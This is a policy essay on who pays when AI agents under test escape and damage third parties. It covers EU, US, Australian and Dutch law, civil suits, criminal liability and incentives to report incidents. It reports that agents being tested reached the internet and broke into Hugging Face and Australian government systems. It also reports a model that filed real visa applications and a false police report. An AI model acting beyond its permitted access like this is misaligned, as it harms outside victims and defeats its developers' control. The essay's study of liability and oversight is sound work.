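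The Commission has a plausible argument. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks to the EU from a model's development as well as its use, and both companies have signed the EU's code of practice. But the exemption would mean little if it ended whenever a test went wrong, and a court might hold that Article 55 covers only models the company has put on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory and does not fit an accidental escape well. It is also unclear whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. According to Bloomberg, the Commission was still asking the companies about this.

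Even if the Commission wins this argument, the clinic gets nothing, because the fine goes into public funds. The Commission might also struggle to collect from a developer with no property or customers in Europe. California's law on recognising foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties, so the state's courts would be unlikely to help. The threat of a fine works only because large developers want to keep selling in Europe.

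### American regulators and victims abroad

The developer's home authorities have a much firmer hold on it. The table compares the main laws they could use with the EU's.

| Law | Largest penalty | Does it reach a developer based elsewhere? | Does it cover harm abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the developer puts models on the EU market | No, the risk must be to the EU |
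| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | It has no exemption for outsiders, but nobody has tested this | Yes in principle, since its definition of catastrophic risk has no geographical limit |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much as in California |
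| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | Yes, if the business practice has a close enough link to California | Unclear |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Usually none for a first breach | Yes, if injury in the United States was foreseeable | Yes, if important conduct took place in the United States |

A developer can violate SB 53 by departing from its own safety framework, even if nobody in California is harmed, so the law might be useful against the clinic's attacker. But only California's attorney general can enforce it, and he has no duty to act for a Dutch clinic.

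California's case against OpenAI rests on two older ideas, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state says OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and created a danger to the public. It also says the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

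California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million users as a separate violation, the total would be $5 billion. How the court counts violations may matter more than the amount in the statute. The state is also asking for any profits from the practices, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*.

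None of this money would compensate a foreign victim. The complaint cites the intrusion into Australian government websites as evidence of the danger, but the state is suing on behalf of Californians. A court could order OpenAI to return money it had obtained unfairly, which would help its customers, but the clinic in the example never paid the developer anything.

An order to change how the company tests its models would be more valuable abroad, because people in California control the tests, and making them safer would also protect computers in Rotterdam and Canberra. Public nuisance claims have worked against companies in California before. Local governments there sued paint makers in 2000 for promoting lead paint, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million. But if a case against an AI developer also took 19 years, the developer would have stopped using its present test methods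 before the case ended.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating and has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) revealed the subpoenas on 15 October in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and the agency confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each runs to more than 50 pages, and officials plan to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks. This is stricter than the standard proposed above, because a company would be liable even if it had no warning.

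The FTC's powers fit the clinic's case in part. Congress has extended the agency's authority to unfair or deceptive practices that involve important conduct in the United States, even if the victims are elsewhere, and the law mentions restitution to foreign victims. But the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first violation, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover money for any victim. The FTC would also have to show that weak security in a laboratory was unfair to consumers, although the clinic was not the developer's customer.

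Elected officials have put pressure on AI companies but have not imposed new penalties. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. Such inquiries can put documents and testimony on the record, and victims may later use them in court.

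### How far Australia got

Australia shows what a government can do when an AI company is based abroad and existing law offers little help. A parliamentary committee heard from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not attend, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A week later, the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

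On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans a new regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that legislation is planned for 2027. The government published the recommendations but kept the review's findings secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well the remedies match the failures.

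OpenAI is not expected to face consequences in Australia for the Medicare intrusion itself, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The planned regulator will have the same difficulty as the EU with a developer that has no business in the country. Australia's leverage over OpenAI comes from the company's customers there and its wish to stay on good terms with governments.

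### Suing for compensation

A civil claim is the only route designed to pay the clinic. It would first have to choose a court.

Dutch courts can hear a claim against a foreign company if the harmful event took place in the Netherlands, and under EU rules they would normally apply Dutch law because the damage happened there. But if the developer keeps all its money in California, a clinic that won in Rotterdam would have to ask a California court to recognise the judgment before it could collect. California usually recognises foreign money judgments, but not if the foreign court lacked authority over the defendant. A developer that had never done business in the Netherlands could argue that it had no connection with the country because the agent, not the company, had chosen the clinic.

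If the clinic sued in California, the court would certainly have authority over the developer, a local company, and the clinic could collect more easily. But the developer might ask the judge to send the case to the Netherlands because a trial there would be more convenient. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in December 1984, the Indian government sued the American company in New York. In 1986, a judge sent the case to India, on condition that the company accept the Indian courts' authority. India had claimed more than $3 billion and settled for $470 million in 1989. An AI developer would have a weaker argument for moving the case than Union Carbide did, because the most important witnesses and records would be in California rather than where the damage occurred.

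The clinic has to prove that the developer was careless wherever it sues for negligence. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a company is careless if it fails to take a precaution for which *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose closer monitoring would cost a developer $5 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $500 million loss by three percentage points. The expected saving is $15 million a year, so the company should have paid for the monitoring.

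Nobody has good figures for *P* in the formula, and the evidence that would help is in the developer's logs. A party to a lawsuit abroad can ask an American federal court to order a company to hand over documents, so the clinic could seek the logs even if it sued at home. It might still need expensive experts to read them, since even METR had to leave much of that work to AI tools after the July attack.

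The clinic would also have to prove causation. If the agent got in through a flaw the clinic had left unpatched for a year, the developer would argue that another intruder could have done the same and that the clinic should bear part of the loss. These arguments would probably reduce the award rather than defeat the claim.

In California, businesses may also be unable to recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. After a gas storage site leaked near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of people moved out and local shops lost their customers, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that the shops could not recover such losses this way. The clinic would therefore have to persuade a court that deleting its records damaged its property. The law has also not yet settled who should pay for what an agent does on its own initiative, as Anthropic itself has warned (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic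 Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

The clinic may decide that suing would cost too much, in which case none of these questions would reach a judge. Suppose it has a 40% chance of recovering its $2 million, which makes the claim worth $800,000 on average. If it had to spend $900,000 on lawyers and experts, it would lose money on average by suing, because each side in an American case usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Victims with similar claims could share the costs in a class action. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity in 2026, so there may be enough victims for one. But their losses and the ways the agents got in would probably differ, so their claims may not be similar enough.

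### Product liability and strict liability

Because carelessness is hard to prove, lawmakers and scholars have looked for rules that don't require victims to prove it. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect or causal link too difficult to prove, a court may presume it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative inside the EU.

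The clinic cannot use the directive, because only individuals can claim. A patient could claim if she were injured because a surgeon could not see her deleted records, and the directive would improve her position if the agent had come from a product on sale. But this agent came from a model in internal testing, and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market. The directive is therefore much better suited to the freight company's agent than to the kind of test that went wrong in 2026. The Commission had also proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

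In the United States, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts treat training and releasing the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, much as they treat blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for the harm even if they had been careful. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages when a small accident reveals that the company had risked a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. This would suit the clinic, because its loss is small but the same failure might have reached a hospital network.

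The proposal is attractive mainly because it would make the developer, which knows most about the risk, weigh all of it when deciding how to test. But courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even with reasonable care, and a developer would argue that a properly isolated test is not dangerous. A company also can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages is a weak deterrent against the disasters that worry people most.

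Some American states are already testing strict liability against OpenAI, though their claims concern its chatbot. Florida's suit alleges negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, and the Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help users it harmed more than it would help strangers whose computers an unreleased agent entered.

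### Can a company be guilty of a hack it did not order?

Laws against hacking punish people who mean to do it. The main US federal offences require intentional access to a computer, and Dutch law requires the intrusion to be both intentional and unlawful. The Budapest Convention, on which many countries base their laws, refers to access "committed intentionally". The clinic's intruder is software, which has no legal personality and cannot be charged. The engineers who started the test may have believed that the agent could not reach the internet.

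Prosecutors might look for someone who had the necessary knowledge. If an engineer saw the agent inside the clinic's system and let it continue, the case would be much stronger, because from then on a person was choosing the intrusion. An engineer who merely failed to read an alert would normally be careless at most. Rules that make a company answer for crimes by its "employees and agents" do not cover an AI agent, because "agent" there means a person or firm authorised to act for the company.

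A civil lawsuit in California will show how far a court will extend a hacking law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, brought what appears to be the first suit over the Hugging Face attack. LASST claims that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*) and wants the court to stop those agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

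Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains LASST's legal argument against OpenAI. California's hacking law applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to. LASST combines it with a state law, in force since January 2026, that prevents a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

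The second law removes an excuse, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. LASST alleges that it did, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The alerts of May and June help its case, but knowing that agents have reached the internet is different from knowing that they are about to break into a particular company. LASST may also have to justify its right to sue, because it was not the victim of the attack. The clinic would not have to, because California's law lets the owner of an affected computer claim compensation.

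According to HeadTopics, Australian police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics also says that the agent broke no current law. That may be right, but the police have not tested it, and the lack of a formal complaint does not establish it.

The Australian review suggests a better-fitting crime, a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age, it would apply if a company developed a model that did something harmful and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. Britain has had this kind of offence for bribery since 2011. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The law also covers foreign companies that do part of their business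 in Britain. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024.

Bribery is easier to define than harmful conduct by a model, and companies had years of official guidance on what counts as an adequate procedure. An AI offence would need similar guidance. Breach of a published policy and failure to act on a known warning would be sensible places to start, because a jury can understand both. The offence would still have limited use against a developer with no presence in the country. A court might convict the company in its absence, but the court would have no property to seize and could not easily bring executives from abroad to trial.

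### The White House accord and other voluntary measures

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The Trump administration argues for voluntary rules partly because AI changes faster than legislation, so a rule that suits this year's models may be pointless or harmful next year. Officials also fear that the United States would lose its lead over China if it regulated heavily. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against what he saw as a patchwork of state AI laws. In it, he complained that some states were in effect regulating beyond their own borders, and he accuses the EU of the same thing.

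AI companies add that safety depends on all of society learning to live with the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI safeguards with seat belts, traffic laws and better roads, which made driving safer without stopping it. But governments made seat belts and traffic laws compulsory, so the comparison equally supports binding rules for AI. OpenAI does not reject all such rules, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

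Critics reply that a voluntary promise is weakest when it matters most, because a company under pressure to release a model has to enforce the rule against itself. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of pledges from 2023 and 2024. On average, they earned about half the available points, and only 17% for protecting model weights. The scores cover only what companies had made public, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret, so the true figures are probably somewhat better. In Europe, civil society groups have urged leaders to enforce the AI Act in full, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

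The accord might still have legal consequences, because the FTC and state attorneys general can sue a company that deceives the public. A signatory that advertises its outside audits and then withholds records from the auditor may have misled its customers, even though the accord itself is not law. California's complaint against OpenAI relies on similar reasoning about earlier safety promises. Regulators can enforce clear promises this way, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

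Auditors can check whether a company follows its own policy, which would make the first part of the standard much easier to apply. Their weakness is that the company pays them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of publicly traded companies, but there is no equivalent board for AI auditors. There may also be too few AI auditors. According to Information Age, the head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked where the people to do such work were in the government's plan.

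An evaluator who works inside an AI company can see alerts as they arrive instead of reading about them a year later. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators this access, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An evaluator at OpenAI could have read the alert of 27 June, but might still have let the test continue. This access would help foreign governments only if evaluators could report to them without the company's permission, which is roughly what the Australian committee recommended.

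Insurers could also check on AI developers, since an insurer that expects to pay if a developer's AI hacks a clinic will ask how the developer isolates its tests. A policy that covers claims worldwide would also leave money for the clinic if the developer went bankrupt. But insurers have little past data to set prices with, and in 2025 several in the United States asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Unless the law requires developers to buy insurance, the most careless ones are the least likely to accept an insurer's conditions.

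Contracts normally bind only the people who sign them. The freight company could negotiate for prompt warnings and access to logs, although developers' standard terms often limit their liability. The clinic had no contract with anyone involved. A government that buys AI services could bargain on its behalf by requiring the developer to accept claims from local victims in local courts and to carry local insurance that covers those claims. The clinic could then sue in Rotterdam and collect there, without having to take the judgment to California.

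## Does the threat of punishment discourage warnings?

Fines and lawsuits could make a developer pay for an AI incident, but they also give it a reason to hide the next one. Responders need to hear about an uncontrolled agent early, before the company knows how bad the incident is or who is at fault. However, a frank account given on the first day may help a regulator or a victim win a case against the company years later.

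Experts at The Future Society's closed session in December 2025 found no single incentive that seemed adequate. They thought harsh penalties discourage companies from disclosing anything, while purely voluntary systems miss serious harm. Compulsory reporting can also produce poor reports that companies write only to comply.

No broad American law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), so public knowledge of such behaviour still depends largely on what companies choose to admit. Companies can also see that their admissions may be used against them in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own reports of losing control of its agents.

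In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily reported an incident to the US government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that the Philadelphia police received a false report of a killing.

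The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies had to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It warned that it would not tolerate late reports, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of penalties or of how anyone would check compliance. Demanding speed was reasonable, since the first application dated from May. But a company that had found something similar in its logs and said nothing would not have been rebuked.

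### When does it pay to keep quiet?

Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into another company's computers. If the developer says nothing, there is a 40% chance that somebody finds out, and fines, lawsuits and lost customers then cost it $100 million. Silence therefore costs $40 million on average. If reporting costs $50 million, a developer that cares only about money keeps quiet. The table shows what could lead it to report.

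| Situation | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% × 100 = 40 | 50 | Silence |
| The regulator makes confession cheaper | 40 | 20 | Report |
| The chance of discovery rises to 60% | 60% × 100 = 60 | 50 | Report |
| Outside help with the incident saves the company 15 | 40 | 50 − 15 = 35 | Report |
| A company caught hiding an incident also pays for 80 of harm that the delay did to others | 40% × 180 = 72 | 50 | Report |

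The last row matters because a warning mostly benefits other people. In the starting case, the company saves 10 by staying silent, while strangers lose 80 because of the delay.

These changes have different effects on how careful the company is before an incident. Suppose a safer test environment costs 3 a year and cuts the annual chance of an incident by ten percentage points. In the starting case, each incident costs the company 40, so the safer environment saves it 4 a year and is worth buying. With a 60% chance of discovery, an incident costs 50 and the saving rises to 5. But if confessing costs only 20, the saving falls to 2 and the company will not buy it. A regulator that wants both warnings and care should offer no more leniency than it needs to get the warning. In this example, lowering the cost of confessing to 39 would be enough.

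This calculation leaves out several factors. Companies do not know how likely they are to be found out, and regulators control only part of what a company loses by confessing, because customers can leave and victims can sue. Some companies report because they think they should. An engineer may want to raise the alarm when their manager does not. Most importantly, a company cannot report an incident until someone recognises it as one, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

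### What pilots and air traffic controllers report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting system, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976, the space agency NASA has collected the reports instead. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

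A pilot who has broken a rule can also avoid the penalty, though not the official finding of a violation, by reporting it, normally within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA also must not have found that the pilot committed another violation in the previous five years.

Denmark's experience gives a rough idea of how much such protection can increase reporting. In 2001, it required air traffic controllers to report incidents, but kept their reports confidential and exempted them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. These protections did not cover accidents, sabotage, or drug or alcohol abuse. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international aviation safety group, the Danish air traffic service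 received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the new system also covered many minor events. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from each. The figures are still good evidence that controllers had not been reporting many incidents.

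### What companies admit about hacks

Studies of companies suggest that the chance of discovery matters a great deal. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that American companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month when a disclosed attack became known and by about 3.6% for a withheld one. The researchers estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. (The match with the invented figure above is a coincidence.)

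Companies seem to have withheld the worse attacks, which would have hurt their share prices anyway, so the larger fall for withheld attacks is not simply a penalty for hiding them. The study also could not include attacks that nobody discovered.

American states differ in when they adopted laws on notifying customers of data breaches, so researchers can compare states before and after adoption. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this with consumer complaints from 2002 to 2009 in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. This is a modest benefit, and the study did not measure how many companies obeyed the laws.

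The most direct evidence on leniency comes from pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their violations if inspectors had visited recently, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. These findings give some support to both ways of changing a company's mind in the worked example. But inspectors choose where to go, so the facilities they visited may have differed from the rest in other respects.

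### The travel bans after Omicron

Governments can also suffer for giving a warning. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. South Africa reported it to the World Health Organization on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening, Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. By 29 November, the United States and many EU countries had also restricted travel from southern Africa.

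South Africa's foreign ministry called the travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The bans also came too late to keep Omicron out of Europe. Dutch health authorities later found it in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa announced the variant. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December because Omicron was already spreading at home. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must not restrict travel more than necessary, but nobody can force them to comply.

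It is hard to know whether the bans made other governments more secretive, because nobody can count the outbreaks that governments hid. South African scientists reported two more forms of Omicron in April 2022, so the bans did not silence them. A ministry might be more cautious than those scientists about admitting that one of its country's largest companies had lost control of an agent. Other countries could respond by blocking that company's models, or all traffic from the country's data centres.

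### Making it cheaper to report

In November 2026, the White House task force moved from threats towards leniency, but accounts differ on whom it wants to protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the task force urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes leniency for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA reports that officials also discussed how critical infrastructure providers could come forward without fear of legal consequences.

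Developers would have more reason to report an incident if confessing reduced their punishment. Protecting victims from punishment could also encourage developers to report, without any leniency for the developers, because it would make discovery more likely. A hospital that does not expect a fine for weak security has less reason to hide an intrusion, and its records may lead investigators to the developer.

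Either kind of relief would protect a company from only some of the consequences of giving a warning. A recommendation to federal agencies does not bind states or private victims, and California sued OpenAI four days after the task force met. Companies that want to warn one another also worry about competition law, so The Future Society recommends an explicit exemption for sharing safety information.

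The task force designing the reporting process for AI companies has no separation like the one between NASA and the FAA in aviation. According to Shorouk News, its members include Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A government AI institute would be a better recipient for the reports, because most institutes cannot punish anyone and rely on developers for access to models. The Future Society also favours trusted intermediaries that would remove companies' names before passing on what they had learned.

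Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only six companies signed the White House accord, so a description of an incident might be enough to identify the developer. Responders also need the developer's name, because the developer may be the only one that can stop the agent. Whoever receives the report would have to pass on that name and the agent's addresses immediately, but could keep the company's analysis of its mistakes confidential.

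### Making it harder to hide

Governments could encourage warnings by punishing concealment more heavily, without reducing the penalty for the incident itself. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and kept the breach secret for about a year. It later paid American states $148 million, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation. Personal liability can influence the people who decide whether to report, even if the company could easily afford a fine.

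But if the chance of discovery is only 10%, getting caught would have to cost the company more than 500 to outweigh a confession that costs 50, and the company may not have that much. Heavy penalties can also discourage someone who has already been silent for a month from coming forward. The penalty for confessing late should therefore always be lower than the penalty for getting caught.

Employees can make discovery more likely if they know whom to tell. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which staff at an AI company worry about a dangerous system but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper proposes a government hotline staffed by specialists, and regular interviews with employees. A worried employee does not stand out if officials routinely interview many people.

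California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers reports to certain managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to foreign governments. The Future Society also wants the law to cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent employees from reporting AI hazards to the authorities.

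Outside checks can reveal incidents even when the people involved are afraid to report them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached, and the developers themselves. According to CNA, some developers spoke up only after researchers had found the incident. That fits the worked example, although a company may also need time to investigate before disclosing an incident.

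The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A bill that Anthropic supports would go further. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophe, and a federal judge would then decide whether to block the model. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is close to the one in California's SB 53, so an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face would probably not meet it.

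IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* relays the criticism that Washington will have to rely on companies' assurances until it can assess advanced AI systems itself. Reports are also of limited use if nobody investigates them. OpenAI notified the EU of the July attack, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation.

### Which remedies could work between rivals?

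No authority above the United States and China could reward them for reporting an accident honestly or punish them for concealing one. They could promise each other leniency, for instance by agreeing not to impose sanctions over an accident the other reports promptly, while keeping the right to claim compensation. Nobody could enforce the promise, and a president whose country's hospitals had just gone offline might break it. The promise would be more believable for small incidents, and the two governments could build some trust by keeping it several times. Their planned incident channel would be a good place to start.

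Penalties for concealment are weaker still between great powers, and the Soviet Union never had to compensate other countries for its silence after Chernobyl.

Rival countries have had more success when they separate investigation from blame. Under international aviation rules that cover the United States, China and Russia, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. After a Chinese airliner crashed in March 2022, American investigators helped to recover data from its flight recorders in a Washington laboratory, despite poor relations between the two governments. But the rules could not make China share its conclusions, and three years later it had not published a final report. A joint technical team for AI incidents might likewise get help with the evidence but not a full public account.

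A whistleblower who warns a rival government risks prosecution as a spy. Alexander Nikitin, a former Russian naval officer, helped a Norwegian environmental group describe the danger from radioactive waste at Russia's northern naval bases. Russia arrested him for treason in 1996, and a court did not acquit him until the end of 1999. A treaty is unlikely to protect such people, since each government would fear that the other would use the protection to recruit informants.

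Independent detection requires the least trust. A worldwide network of monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although the test-ban treaty that created the network has never come into force. No such network exists for AI, but partner governments could pool reports from victims, cloud providers and security companies. A rival that knew about this would have less reason to expect that it could hide an incident by staying silent.

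### Can a reckless developer buy immunity?

Critics of leniency can fairly object that a developer could take reckless risks, report the result within the deadline and escape punishment. The example shows that this danger is real, because the company stopped buying the safer test environment once confessing carried little penalty.

The best reply is that the law can prevent a report from being used against whoever made it, while still allowing punishment for the conduct it describes. Similarly, in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that the government may force witnesses to testify against themselves if it does not use the testimony, or anything it learns from it, to prosecute them. It may still prosecute them with evidence from an independent source.

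Suppose the developer whose agent damaged the clinic in Rotterdam reports the intrusion and admits that an engineer ignored an alert two weeks earlier. A regulator could not use that admission against the company but could demand the record of the alert. The clinic could still claim its $2 million. The company's lawyers would object that the regulator knew where to look only because of the report. If the law accepted this argument, as *Kastigar* does for witnesses, a developer could stop regulators from using evidence of its failures by listing them all on the first day. A better rule would require developers to keep such records and let regulators inspect them whatever the report says. Developers that report promptly could receive smaller fines.

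Protection could also exclude deliberate violations, repeated ones and incidents that follow an ignored warning, much as the FAA's rules do. This would make it harder for developers to escape punishment by reporting, but the excluded developers have the most to hide, and their agents may be the most dangerous. They should therefore still pay less if they report than if somebody else exposes them. How much less depends on the chance of discovery. If that chance is 40%, the regulator in the worked example has to keep the penalty for a developer that reports below 40 to get a warning. If it is 80%, the regulator could charge a reckless developer 75 and still expect a warning.
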